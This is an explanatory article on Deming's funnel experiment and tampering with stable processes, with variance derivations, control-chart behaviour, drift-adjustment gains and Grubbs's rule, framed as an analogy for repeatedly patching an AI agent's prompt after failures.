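# Deming's funnel experiment and the habit of rewriting an AI agent's prompt after every failure

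## The funnel experiment and what Deming meant by tampering

The funnel experiment is a classroom demonstration of over-correction. Someone repeatedly drops a marble through a funnel at a target and, between drops, moves the funnel or leaves it alone according to a fixed rule. W. Edwards Deming (1900–1993), an American statistician who taught quality management to manufacturers in Japan and later in the United States, used the experiment to show that a person who corrects a steady process after each miss ends up missing by more. He called such corrections tampering. Teachers of statistics and operations management still perform the demonstration, some with a marble and others with dice, a spreadsheet or a toy dart gun.

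### The apparatus and the four rules

In *Tampering Dynamics*, Georgantzas and Orsini describe a stand that holds a funnel at a fixed height above a sheet of gridded paper, with the point (0, 0) as the target. The experimenter drops a marble through the funnel, waits for it to roll to a stop, marks the spot and drops it again. The marks scatter because of friction and small differences in how the marble rattles down the funnel. The experimenter tries to get the marble to stop as near the target as possible, but can control only where the funnel points.

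Deming compared four ways of choosing. Let zₖ stand for the place where the marble stops on drop k, measured from the target, so that zₖ is also the error on that drop. Let fₖ stand for the position of the funnel, measured from the target too. With the signs that Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, gives them, the rules are these:

- **Rule 1.** Leave the funnel fixed, aimed at the target: fₖ₊₁ = 0.
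- **Rule 2.** Move the funnel from its last position by the size of the last error, in the opposite direction: fₖ₊₁ = fₖ − zₖ.
- **Rule 3.** Set the funnel opposite the last error, measuring from the target: fₖ₊₁ = −zₖ.
- **Rule 4.** Set the funnel directly over the spot where the marble last came to rest: fₖ₊₁ = zₖ.

Rules 2 and 3 are easy to confuse because they differ only in the starting point of the correction. Suppose the funnel stands 3 inches to the right of the target and the marble stops 6 inches to the right of the target. Under Rule 2, the experimenter moves the funnel 6 inches left from where it stands, which puts it 3 inches left of the target. Under Rule 3, the experimenter places the funnel 6 inches left of the target. Deming labelled Rule 2 "Memory 1", because the experimenter has to know where the funnel last stood, and he labelled Rules 3 and 4 "No memory". Pyzdek's *Tampering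 effects and diagnosis* omits the minus sign from Rule 3, which makes it the same as Rule 4.

Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* uses a worked example from Deming's *The New Economics* that applies the same sequence of chance displacements along a line to all four rules. The table shows where the marble stops on each of the first seven drops, with negative numbers to the left of the target. The funnel never moves under Rule 1, so that row also shows the chance displacements themselves.

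| | Drop 1 | Drop 2 | Drop 3 | Drop 4 | Drop 5 | Drop 6 | Drop 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | −5 | 2 |
| Rule 2 | 0 | −3 | 6 | −1 | 3 | −10 | 7 |
| Rule 3 | 0 | −3 | 6 | −4 | 9 | −14 | 16 |
| Rule 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The third drop shows how Rule 2 can make a miss larger. On the second drop, chance carried the marble 3 units to the left, so the experimenter moves the funnel 3 units to the right. But the earlier push doesn't carry over to the third drop, so the move has nothing to cancel. This time chance carries the marble 3 units to the right, which adds to the funnel's shift, and the marble lands 6 units from the target. With a fixed funnel, it would have landed 3 units away.

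Over the seven drops, the worst miss is 5 units with the funnel fixed, 10 under Rule 2, 16 under Rule 3 and 7 under Rule 4. Another seven drops could have given different results, and Rule 4 looks almost harmless in these. In the long run, Rule 2 doubles the variance of the results, and Rules 3 and 4 increase it even more.

### The rules at work

Pyzdek's example of Rule 1 is a factory whose staff adjust a process only when a control chart shows a reason to. A control chart plots results in time order, with upper and lower limits calculated from the process's own data. The staff leave the settings alone as long as the points stay between the limits and form no pattern.

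Most people tend to follow Rule 2. Georgantzas and Orsini describe a conference room where someone comes in from the hallway, feels hot and turns the thermostat down. Someone else arrives while the room is on the cool side of its cycle and turns it up, and by evening the temperature has varied more than it would have if nobody had touched the thermostat. SPC for Excel's *Over-controlling a Process* (2006) describes a chemical company where its writer once worked, which dried PVC resin to a target of 0.2% moisture. Every two hours the operator took a sample, then raised the temperature if the moisture was above target and lowered it if it was below. According to the article, this increased the variation. Neave's *12 Days to Deming* (2022) describes a case from Ford, where an expensive compensation device acted according to whether a value was above or below target. The results varied less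 with the device switched off.

None of these people was being careless. Olsen has a student fire a toy dart at a vertical line on the blackboard, then asks the class where the student should aim next. If the dart lands to the right of the line, some of the class always say to aim left, and usually somebody who has done some rifle shooting disagrees.

For Rule 3, Pyzdek imagines a worker preparing a chemical solution that comes out 10 units above the desired value. To get the average right, the worker tries to make the next batch 10 units too low. Georgantzas and Orsini cite arms races and price wars as examples of the same rule. These fit less well because two shops in a price war have no common target to measure a miss from, but they do show the growing swings that Rule 3 produces.

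Rule 4 works like the children's game in which each player whispers to the next the story they have just heard. Georgantzas and Orsini see the same pattern in on-the-job training, where every new employee learns from the one before, and in building plans that engineers redraw from the last set of plans without checking the building itself. Olsen adds the example of an operator who tries to match the colour of each piece to the previous piece. These people are all trying to be consistent, and each copy may be good, but they no longer compare their work with the original.

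### Who devised it

Deming described the funnel experiment in *Out of the Crisis* (1986, pages 327 to 332), in a chapter on common causes, special causes and the stable system. He returned to it at greater length in *The New Economics*, on pages 194 to 209 of the 1993 edition according to *Using a Spreadsheet Version of Deming's Funnel Experiment in Quality Management*.

Accounts of who invented the funnel experiment differ. The Deming Institute says Deming devised it, but Georgantzas and Orsini report that in *Out of the Crisis* he credited the idea to Lloyd S. Nelson, the director of statistical methods at Nashua Corporation. Olsen also says Deming attributed the original demonstration to Nelson. It is more likely that Nelson had the idea and Deming made it famous, because two separate readings of Deming's own book deserve more weight than a sentence on a web page that cites no text. The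 two men knew each other. According to a history published by NZOQ, the New Zealand Organisation for Quality, Deming urged Nashua to find an experienced statistician while he was a consultant there, and on his advice the company hired Nelson from General Electric, where Nelson had worked for almost 30 years.

Georgantzas and Orsini report that Deming also acknowledged the physicist Lord Rayleigh, for his work on vibration and sound, and Frank Grubbs, for work on the best way to converge on a target. The credit to Grubbs is a little surprising in a lesson about leaving things alone, and it suggests Deming knew that people should sometimes move the funnel.

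### Common causes, special causes and tampering

The argument behind the funnel experiment predates it. In a memorandum of 16 May 1924, Walter Shewhart of the Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the first modern control chart as a way to distinguish two types of variation. He called their causes chance and assignable, and Deming called them common and special.

A common cause is a source of variation always present in a process and affecting every result. NHS Education for Scotland's *Understanding variation* adds that such causes affect everyone who works in the system, which is a good reason not to blame or praise one person for them. A special cause comes from outside the usual system, and someone who looks for it can identify it. Neave illustrates the difference with the arrival time of a school bus. The number of people waiting at the stops, the proportion of red lights and ordinary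 traffic are common causes, which together make the bus a few minutes early or late on any given day. A serious accident on the road or an unusually heavy snowfall is a special cause.

A process is stable when its results vary only from common causes, so that their average and spread stay the same. The funnel under Rule 1 is a stable process. A stable process can still produce faulty work at a steady rate, which readers of Deming often miss.

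Deming also used the red bead experiment to make this point. As Olsen describes it, blindfolded "workers" dip paddles into a bin of red and white beads, and each red bead counts as a defect. Neave played the foreman in a performance with an audience of statisticians. His workers' counts ranged from 3 red beads to 13, and at the end of the third week he dismissed the three workers who had drawn the most red beads. All 24 counts fell within the limits of the control chart. The workers' results differed only by luck, and the only way to get fewer red beads was to change what was in the bin.

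Tampering means adjusting a stable process in response to a result that common causes explain. Reshef gives Deming's definition, from *The New Economics*, as "action on the system without action on the fundamental cause of the trouble". Deming held that a stable process improves only through a fundamental change, such as a better bin of beads or a lower funnel. He objected to changes that people make because of the latest result and that leave the source of the scatter in place. He applied the objection to good results as well as bad ones. A manager who resets the machine after an unusually fine piece, hoping for more of the same, makes the later output worse just as surely as one who resets it after a bad piece.

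A faulty item does not by itself show that anything has changed, because a process that has always produced some bad items will produce another one without any new cause. Reshef reports Deming's warning that specification limits, the range within which a product is acceptable, are no guide to when someone should act. They come from what somebody wants, whereas the limits on a control chart come from what the process has done.

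Lean Blog's *Two Kinds of Mistakes* (2025) describes two ways a manager can misjudge the cause of a result. The first is to attribute the result to a special cause when it came from the system, which leads to tampering and often to blaming someone. A parent who complains to the bus company after one morning of red lights makes this mistake. The second is to attribute the result to the system when it had a special cause, so nobody looks for a fault that could have been found and removed. An example is a parent who shrugs off a bus that has come twenty minutes late every day since the bridge closed. A manager can easily avoid the first mistake entirely by never reacting, or the second by always reacting, but will then make the other as often as possible.

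Deming thought that managers mostly err by reacting too much. *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* reports his estimate that 94% of issues come from misread common-cause variation, and Georgantzas and Orsini attribute 80 to 90% of the variation in products and services to common causes. These general estimates can't establish what causes the variation in a process that nobody has measured. Deming's advice also depends heavily on the process being stable. If its average moves by itself, a fixed funnel may be the wrong choice.

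### An AI agent and its prompt

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file editor. The people who deploy it write a prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives at the start of every task. One attempt by the agent at one task is a run. The model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two runs of the same task under the same prompt can end differently, much as two drops through the same funnel can land in different places. Suppose an agent that answers customers' emails promises somebody a refund that the company does not give, and someone adds a sentence about refunds to the prompt. This is a prompt patch, a change to the standing instructions in response to an observed failure. The next week the agent makes some other mistake, and someone adds another sentence. The question is whether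 the person who rewrites the prompt after every failure is moving the funnel or repairing a fault that would otherwise come back. No published study appears to have tested Deming's four rules on prompts, so any answer has to rest partly on inference from what is known about adjustment in general and about prompts in particular.

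## How each rule changes the spread of results

Deming's claim that correction makes a stable process worse follows from arithmetic, so anyone can check it without running the experiment. The same arithmetic applies to anything people adjust after each result, as long as the random variation in one result is independent of that in the next.

Measure positions along a single line, as in Deming's worked example. (On a flat sheet, the algebra applies separately to the left-right and forward-back distances.) On each drop, the marble stops at the funnel's position plus a chance error, eₖ:

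zₖ = fₖ + eₖ

The errors average zero and are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. Their variance, s², is the average of their squares. Its square root, s, is the standard deviation, which gives the size of a typical miss in ordinary units such as inches. Adding independent errors, or subtracting one from another, gives a result whose variance is the sum of their variances. Subtraction doesn't lower the total because two independent errors are as likely to lie on opposite sides as on the same side.

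### Deriving the four rules

Under Rule 1, the funnel stays at zero, so each result is its own error and the variance is s². No other rule can do better on a stable process. Any adjustment can use only past results, so the funnel's position is independent of the next error. The average squared miss is therefore s² plus the average squared distance between funnel and target, and that sum is smallest when the funnel stays at the target.

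For Rule 2, put the result of drop k into the rule:

fₖ₊₁ = fₖ − zₖ = fₖ − (fₖ + eₖ) = −eₖ

zₖ₊₁ = eₖ₊₁ − eₖ

Each result is the current error minus the previous one. Older errors cancel out, so the results don't get steadily worse. From the second drop onward, the variance is s² + s² = 2s², and the standard deviation is √2·s, or about 1.41s.

Each error is now added to one result and subtracted from the next, so neighbouring results tend to fall on opposite sides of the target. Their correlation, which runs from −1 for perfect opposition to 1 for perfect agreement, is −s² divided by 2s², or −1/2. Results two or more drops apart share no error, so their correlation is zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, neighbouring results lie on opposite sides of the target two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for a fixed funnel.

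SPC for Excel found the same widening in a simulation of 100 drops, where the circle of marks was about 41% larger under Rule 2 than under Rule 1. Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment*, which accompanies a program that simulates 1,000 drops under each rule, also gives the variance as twice the original. Cleary's *Wanda Ring's Strategy Goes Awry*, a puzzle about a technician who adjusts an extrusion machine after every reading, wrongly gives the increase in variance as about 50%, and none of its four answer choices is a doubling.

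For Rules 3 and 4, the same substitution gives a chain that never cancels. Under Rule 3, the funnel goes to −zₖ, so

zₖ₊₁ = eₖ₊₁ − zₖ = eₖ₊₁ − eₖ + eₖ₋₁ − eₖ₋₂ + …

Under Rule 4, the funnel goes to zₖ, so

zₖ₊₁ = eₖ₊₁ + zₖ = eₖ₊₁ + eₖ + eₖ₋₁ + eₖ₋₂ + …

If the funnel starts over the target, the result of drop k combines k errors, each counted once, so its variance is ks² under both rules. The rules differ only in the signs of the errors. Alternating signs make the marble swing from side to side, while all plus signs make it wander.

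### Why Rule 3 grows no faster than Rule 4

The standard deviation at drop k is s√k under both Rule 3 and Rule 4. Its growth slows as the drops go on, so it reaches 5s at drop 25 and 10s at drop 100. Most descriptions nevertheless make Rule 3 sound far more violent than Rule 4. Reshef writes that the system "explodes" under Rule 3 but gets further and further from the target under Rule 4. Georgantzas and Orsini describe an accelerating swing under Rule 3, and Neave calls the rule "berserk" in a course workbook from NZOQ (2022).

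Deming's own numbers at first seem to show an explosion. The University of Alberta's *The Funnel Experiment* reproduces all fifteen drops of his example, and the last ten appear below with the funnel's position before each drop. Each result is the funnel's position plus the error. Under Rule 1, the result is the error itself.

| Drop | Error | Rule 2: funnel | Rule 2: result | Rule 3: funnel | Rule 3: result | Rule 4: funnel | Rule 4: result |
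|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −5 | −5 | −10 | −9 | −14 | 7 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 14 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −16 | −14 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 14 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −12 | −11 | 4 | 5 |
| 11 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −10 | −8 | 4 | 6 |
| 13 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 14 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −6 | −4 | 4 | 6 |
| 15 | −4 | −2 | −6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

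(The Alberta page prints the last funnel position under Rule 4 as 2. It should be 6, where the marble stopped on drop 14.)

Over all fifteen drops, the average squared miss is 7.6 under Rule 1, 20.7 under Rule 2, 84.7 under Rule 3 and 17.8 under Rule 4. On these figures Rule 3 is nearly five times as bad as Rule 4, but its swings get smaller after drop 7, and by drop 15 the marble is back on the target. This was due to chance rather than the rule. From drop 8 onward, the random error happened to be to the right on every even drop and to the left on every odd one, which shortened the swing each time.

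Reversing the direction of every second error in the series exactly swaps the distances from the target under Rule 3 and Rule 4, so that Rule 4 produces the miss of 16 units and Rule 3 looks almost harmless. If the marble is as likely to stray left as right, the reversed series was just as likely as the one Deming used. So every series that makes Rule 3 look worse has an equally likely partner that makes Rule 4 look worse by the same amount.

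Rule 3 probably seems to explode because of the jumps between drops. Under Rule 4, each result differs from the last by a single error, with standard deviation s, however far the marble has strayed. Under Rule 3, the marble crosses to the other side of the target each time, so the jump is about twice its current distance from the target. At drop 25, the standard deviation of the jump is about 10s. On a flat sheet, these crossings leave two fans of marks on opposite sides of the target, the "bow tie" that Minitab and others describe.

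Rule 3 does have the advantage of keeping the average result close to the target. Two neighbouring results add up to a single error, since zₖ₊₁ + zₖ = eₖ₊₁, so the misses nearly cancel in the average. Over a long run with an even number of drops, the average under Rule 3 has only half the variance of the average with a fixed funnel. A worker who makes one chemical batch too weak because the last was too strong will get an excellent average from poor batches. Under Rule 4, the average wanders along with the results. In Deming's fifteen drops, the average result is 0.07 units from the target under Rule 3 and 3.3 units under Rule 4.

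Under Rules 3 and 4, the variance of the results grows without limit, but given enough time the marble comes back close to the target again and again, sometimes after enormous waits. So it is not strictly true that the marble goes off in one direction and "will not return" under Rule 4, as SPC for Excel says, or that the results under both rules eventually wander off to infinity, as Minitab says. A manager who sees the results improve for a while may mistake this for a recovery, as the last eight drops under Rule 3 would suggest.

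### The cost in rejected pieces

A 41% increase in the standard deviation can cause a much larger increase in the number of bad results. Suppose a customer rejects any piece more than 3s from the target, and the errors follow the normal distribution. With a fixed funnel, 0.27% of results fall outside the limits, or about one in 370. Under Rule 2, the limits are only 3/1.414 = 2.12 standard deviations from the target, so about 3.4% of results fall outside them, or roughly one in 30. That is more than twelve times the reject rate with a fixed funnel.

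Tampering multiplies rejects by a larger factor when they were rarer to begin with. With limits at 2s, Rule 2 raises the share of results outside the limits from 4.6% to 15.7%, a little more than triple. With limits at 4s, it raises the share from 0.006% to 0.47%, more than seventy times the original share.

The spread under Rules 3 and 4 grows the longer someone follows them, so no single figure describes it. With limits at 3s, the chance of a reject is about 34% on drop 10 and 76% on drop 100.

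### Correcting part of the error, or the average error

Few people who adjust a machine follow Rule 2 exactly. A cautious operator might correct only part of each miss. Let g stand for the gain, the fraction of the last error that the operator corrects:

fₖ₊₁ = fₖ − gzₖ = (1 − g)fₖ − geₖ

With g = 1 this is Rule 2, and with g = 0 the funnel never moves. For anything between, the funnel keeps a fading trace of all the earlier errors. After many drops, the variance of its position settles at a value F, which the next adjustment must leave unchanged:

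F = (1 − g)²F + g²s²

Solving this gives F = gs²/(2 − g). The next error adds its own s², so the variance of the results is

s² + gs²/(2 − g) = 2s²/(2 − g)

Any gain above zero increases the variance of a stable process's results. Correcting half of each error raises the variance by a third, while correcting a tenth raises it by about 5%. That smaller increase is worth accepting when the process drifts.

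Another cautious policy is to wait. The operator leaves the funnel alone for n drops, averages the results, and then moves the funnel once by that average in the opposite direction. *Deming's Funnel Problem* recommends this as the best statistical procedure for aiming a funnel. Suppose the funnel stands a distance a from where it should. The average of the n results is a plus the average of n errors, so the correction removes a completely and leaves the funnel off target by the average error, whose variance is s²/n. The variance of later results about the target is then

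s² + s²/n = s²(1 + 1/n)

If the operator averages n results before each correction, the variance is s²(1 + 1/n). That is 2s² with n = 1, the same as Rule 2, and 1.1s² with n = 10. The added variance doesn't build up when the operator repeats the procedure, because each new correction removes the error left by the last one. Correcting after every result with a gain of 2/(n + 1) gives the same variance as averaging n results.

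| Gain | Variance of results | Standard deviation | Results to average for the same variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00s² | 1.41s | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33s² | 1.15s | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.11s² | 1.05s | 9 |
| 0.1 | 1.05s² | 1.03s | 19 |

The formula for averaging also shows when a single correction to a badly aimed funnel is worth making. Left alone, the funnel gives an average squared miss of a² + s². Correcting by the average of n drops changes this to s² + s²/n, which is smaller only if the funnel is off by more than s/√n. After one drop, the correction helps only if the aim is off by more than a standard deviation, but after 25 drops, an error of more than a fifth of a standard deviation is enough. A stable process can still be off target, so it is sensible to collect enough results to estimate the error before correcting it.

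### What control charts show under each rule

Under Rule 2, the usual control charts tend to hide tampering. Georgantzas and Orsini report a study in which Sparks and Field (2000) simulated 200 drops under each rule and divided them into 50 samples of four. They plotted each sample's range (the gap between its largest and smallest result) on one chart and its average on another. The limits for the averages are calculated from the ranges. Such charts assume that the values are independent and have a constant variance. Under Rule 2 the values are not independent, and under Rules 3 and 4 they also lack a constant variance.

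Under Rule 2, the averages stayed unusually close to the centre line. Sparks and Field explained that the larger variance widens the control limits. A second reason is that the averages themselves vary less. Adding four neighbouring results under Rule 2 cancels all the errors except the newest and the one just before the sample began, so the average of the four has a variance of s²/8, against s²/4 for a fixed funnel. The operator therefore doubles the variance of the product but sees a chart that looks better than normal.

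Charts of single results have a similar weakness. Their limits usually come from the moving range, the gap between each result and the one before it. Under Rule 2, consecutive results tend to fall on opposite sides of the target, so these gaps are 1.73 times as large as with a fixed funnel, although the standard deviation is only 1.41 times as large. This makes the limits so wide that, if the errors are normally distributed, only about one point in 4,000 falls outside them, compared with one in 370 for a stable process that nobody adjusts. A better way to detect tampering is to look for results that switch sides of the target too often, or to compare the spread with that of a period when nobody adjusted anything.

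Under Rule 3, the pattern on a chart of averages depends on whether the sample size is odd or even, which had puzzled people who used the charts. With samples of four, the results pair off and nearly cancel, so the averages have the same small variance as under Rule 2, s²/8. They look even closer to the centre line than under Rule 2 because the much larger spread of single results widens the chart's limits. With samples of five, one result is left unpaired, so the averages alternate above and below the line, and the swings tend to grow with more drops.

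The chart looks badly out of control under Rule 4 because four neighbouring results stay close together wherever the marble has wandered, so their ranges are small and the limits narrow. The variance within a sample averages 0.83s², slightly less than with a fixed funnel, but the whole sample may be 10s from the target by drop 100. For processes that wander, Sparks and Field recommended a different chart, which plots a running total of the residuals, the parts of each result that earlier results couldn't predict. The residual is the new result minus the last one under Rule 4, and the sum of the two under Rule 3. Either calculation gives the original chance error. If the funnel's position was recorded, subtracting it from the result gives the same error under any rule.

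### Over-adjustment in a classroom and in factories

People adjust less systematically than the rules assume. *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* describes a classroom test in which three student volunteers launched a ball from a tabletop catapult and measured how far it went. For the first 25 or so launches they changed nothing, and the control limits were 11.1 inches apart. The instructor then asked them to hit a target of 80 inches and let them adjust the rubber band, the elevation and the ball seat as they liked. The gap between the limits grew to 28.1 inches.

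That is more than Rule 2 can explain. The limits came from moving ranges, so full correction after each launch should have widened the gap between them by a factor of 1.73, to about 19 inches. The students probably overcorrected, since they had several settings to change and couldn't know exactly what each would do. Some correction was needed, because the untouched catapult had averaged 82.1 inches. Their adjustments moved the average to 78.9 inches, a little nearer the target, but made the scatter far wider. One correction of about 2 inches, based on the average of the first 25 launches, would have brought the average closer to the target with less scatter. In a last round the students held the catapult steady and released the ball the same way each time, and the gap between the limits fell to 8.9 inches. That round had no target, though, and the average was 84.1 inches. One team did the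 three rounds in a fixed order, so practice may explain part of the final improvement.

Factory evidence is harder to check against the algebra. Neave (2021), in *Optional Extras*, treats Ford's process as Rule 2 with the compensation device on and as Rule 1 with it off. If the device corrected each error fully, switching it off should have halved the variance. The resin dryer is weaker evidence because SPC for Excel gives no moisture readings from before or after anyone stopped adjusting the temperature, and its *Variation and Funnel Experiment* tells a very similar story with a different moisture target and more frequent checks. It is also uncertain whether the dryer was stable, since Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, argues that continuous processes seldom meet the conditions under which active control does harm.

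In *Industrial Quality Improvement*, Andrews (2022) recalls working on photographic film at Eastman Kodak, where adjustment had become routine. Staff tested the ingredients of each layer and corrected any that were outside the specification. They then coated a short trial length of film, tested it and changed the formula. They coated a second trial length and changed the formula again before the main run. If the colour balance was still wrong, they added dyes to the finished rolls.

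In 1986, the company began a programme of statistical process control, and the staff looked for the sources of the variation. They found that the kettles used for the light-sensitive emulsion differed, so they made each type of emulsion in only one kettle. Operators had been siphoning as much liquid as they could off a settled gel whose density varied, and they switched to siphoning down to a fixed level. One operator admitted a mistake that had delayed a batch, which led the team to discover that gel kept warm too long lost some of its chemical buffering. The staff then set a time limit and threw away any gel that exceeded it.

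According to Andrews, the standard deviation of the film's sensitivity between batches fell from 10 units to about 1, the smallest the test could measure. Some products that had needed six formula changes each time the factory made them went six months without any. Andrews reconstructed many of his charts from memory and simulated data, but he gives these as the overall results. He doesn't claim that the formula changes had been adding to the variation, and they probably weren't the main problem. Giving up Rule 2 can at most halve the variance, but the variance at Kodak fell by a factor of about 100, so most of the improvement must have come from changes to the kettles, the siphoning and the gel.

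## When adjusting after each error is the right policy

Rule 1 is the best policy for a stable process already on target. Macgregor objected that such processes are uncommon in the continuous process industries, which had used active control with excellent results for decades. Georgantzas and Orsini report that he used the funnel to support his case by comparing control with no control when the average drifts.

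### Why processes drift

*EWMA and industrial applications to feedback adjustment and control* points out that Deming's warning against adjusting after each error doesn't apply to many industrial processes, because their averages shift and drift, which means successive results aren't independent. Shewhart still had good reason to worry about needless adjustment. According to the paper, the managers of a Western Electric plant approached him because they knew that adjustments often made matters worse, and he then developed the control chart.

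The statisticians George Box and Alberto Luceño go further in *Statistical control by monitoring and feedback adjustment* (1997), which opens with a chapter called "Control in a Nonstationary World". *Process Management in a Non-Stationary World* summarises their argument that processes people build will drift off target if nobody adjusts them, that the inputs causing the drift are drifting too, and that removing the drift is often too expensive or technically impossible. On this view, the funnel experiment is a useful special case that doesn't generalise well.

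In a chemical plant, drift can come from changes in raw material. Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (1992) that these changes have lasting effects because material lingers in mixing tanks and the plant recovers and reuses some of its chemicals. Plants often mix material deliberately to make the incoming stock more uniform, and an oil refinery can't do much about differences in crude oil. In such a plant, each batch resembles the one before, so the next result is partly predictable and an operator can correct for it.

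Defenders of control charts reply that they have always known about drift. Wynne, in *George Box and the 1.5-Sigma Shift*, a forum post criticising a later paper by Box and Luceño, says that drift is one of the main reasons for keeping a chart. He also rejects their claim that the second law of thermodynamics rules out a process with a fixed average. He is right that a factory isn't a closed system, although he states the law backwards. They mainly disagree about drift that people can detect but can't trace or can't afford to remove. Box and Luceño would compensate for it, while Wynne says nobody has shown that this is likely to be practical or helpful.

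### The best gain under drift

Suppose the table under the funnel slips a little before each drop, so that the marble's average landing point takes a random step. The steps average zero, have variance w², and are independent of each other and of the chance errors. Let hₖ stand for the distance between the target and the average landing point on drop k, so that zₖ = hₖ + eₖ. After the drop, the experimenter corrects a fraction g of the error, and then the average takes its next step, dₖ₊₁:

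hₖ₊₁ = hₖ − gzₖ + dₖ₊₁ = (1 − g)hₖ − geₖ + dₖ₊₁

After many drops, the variance of h settles at a value H that the next drop leaves unchanged:

H = (1 − g)²H + g²s² + w²

Solving for H and adding the variance of the next chance error gives the variance of the results:

s² + H = 2s²/(2 − g) + w²/(g(2 − g))

The first term is the variance that the same gain produces on a stable process, and it rises with g. The second comes from drift that the experimenter hasn't yet corrected, and it falls as g rises towards 1. Their sum is smallest when

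g²/(1 − g) = w²/s²

and at that gain the variance is s²/(1 − g).

If w² = 0.5s², a typical step is about 0.7 of a typical chance error. The best gain is then 0.5, which gives results with a variance of 2s². Rule 2 gives 2.5s². With a fixed funnel, the variance on the kth drop after someone last centred it is s² + kw², which is 2.5s² on the third drop, 3s² on the fourth and 11s² on the twentieth. So from the fourth drop on, Rule 2, which Deming used as a warning, does better than leaving the funnel alone. With slower drift, the fixed funnel does better than Rule 2 for longer. If w² = 0.01s², it does better for the first 100 drops.

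Part of each miss comes from bad aim, which will still be there on the next drop, and the rest comes from chance error, which won't. The best gain, g = H/(H + s²), is the share of the average squared miss that comes from bad aim. Without drift, a centred funnel has no bad aim to correct, so g is 0. When the drift steps are much larger than the chance errors, nearly all of the miss comes from bad aim, so g approaches 1.

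| Drift, w²/s² | Best gain | Variance at best gain | Variance at gain 0.2 | Variance under Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00s² | 1.11s² | 2.00s² |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.25s² | 1.25s² | 2.05s² |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00s² | 2.50s² | 2.50s² |
| 3.2 | 0.8 | 5.00s² | 10.00s² | 5.20s² |

Few people know how fast their process drifts, so it matters how much a wrong gain increases the variance. *Process Management in a Non-Stationary World* reports that Box and Luceño suggest 0.2 as a reasonable gain for a range of practical situations. That gain adds 11% to the variance of a stable process, whereas the variance of a drifting process grows without limit if it is never adjusted. In a simulation the article describes, with drift corresponding to w² = 0.5s², gains of 0.2 and 0.5 performed much alike. Over a long run, the formula gives 25% more variance, or 12% more standard deviation, with a gain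 of 0.2 than with 0.5. Under heavy drift 0.2 is a poor choice, as the last row of the table shows.

Drift can also go steadily in one direction, as when a cutting tool wears. If the average moves by c on each drop, a funnel with gain g ends up c/g behind, which is five drops' worth of drift when g is 0.2. An operator who knows the rate of wear can avoid the lag by adding c to each correction.

### A process that starts off target

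A process can need adjustment even when its average never moves. Someone sets up a machine for a new job, the setting is a little wrong, and every piece is off by the same unknown amount plus a chance error. Frank Grubbs, whose work on converging to a target Deming acknowledged, studied this problem in 1954. His rule is to correct the whole of the first error, half of the second, a third of the third, and so on:

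fₖ₊₁ = fₖ − zₖ/k

Suppose the set-up leaves the aim 6 units to the right of the target, and the chance errors are the first five from Deming's worked example. Negative numbers are to the left.

| Drop | Aim | Chance error | Result | Share corrected | Funnel moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | all | 6 left |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 1/2 | 1.5 right |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 1/3 | 1.5 left |
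| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 left |
| 5 | −0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 1/5 | 0.9 left |

The first chance error was zero, so the first correction was exactly right. In general, the first correction removes the set-up error but puts a chance error in its place, as Rule 2 does. The shrinking corrections that follow reduce this error by averaging it with later ones. After n drops, the aim is off by the average of the n chance errors, with the sign reversed. In the example that average is 1.4, so after the fifth correction the funnel points 1.4 units left of the target.

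The next result therefore has a variance of s²(1 + 1/n), the same as if the operator had waited for n results and corrected once by their average. But an operator who waits makes n pieces with the initial wrong setting, rather than the one made under Grubbs's rule. Over the second to the twentieth drops, the expected squared misses under Grubbs's rule total about 3.5s² more than those of a perfectly aimed funnel, compared with 19s² more under Rule 2.

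Trietsch (1998), in *The Harmonic Rule for Process Setup Adjustment with Quadratic Loss*, reports that Grubbs proved his rule minimises the expected squared miss at every step. Correcting the whole first error makes sense only if the operator knows nothing about the likely size of the set-up error. If set-up errors vary from job to job around zero with variance v, the best share of the error to correct after drop k is 1/(k + s²/v). When v equals s², the best corrections are half of the first error and a third of the second. As v falls to zero, the corrections also shrink to zero, which is Rule 1.

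Grubbs's shrinking corrections and the constant gain for a drifting process are both cases of the Kalman filter, which updates an estimate by giving each new measurement more weight when the existing estimate is less certain. *A unifying view of some process adjustment methods* (2003) derives Grubbs's rules and several other feedback schemes from this filter. With w² = 0.5s² and no prior knowledge of the aim, the filter's successive gains are 1, 0.6, 0.52 and 0.51, and they settle at 0.5. Without drift, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. An operator who keeps using Grubbs's rule after the process starts to drift will respond too slowly, because by the hundredth drop the rule corrects only 1% of the error.

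### Leaving small errors alone

The discussion so far has left out the cost of adjustment. An operator may have to stop a machine to reset it, and the stoppage costs the same whether the change is large or small. *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy* (Del Castillo and Göb, 2019) describes the solution that Box and Gwilym Jenkins published in 1963. The operator keeps a running estimate of how far off target the process is and does nothing while the estimate stays within the dead band, the range between two limits on either side of the target. When the estimate goes outside the band, the operator corrects the whole estimated deviation.

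The estimate is an exponentially weighted moving average, which moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. Suppose the fraction is a half, the dead band extends 2 units either side of the target, and the marble lands at 2, −1, 3 and 4. Starting from zero, the estimate goes to 1, 0, 1.5 and 2.75. The experimenter leaves the funnel alone for the first three drops and moves it 2.75 units to the left after the fourth, whereas under Rule 2 they would have moved it after every drop.

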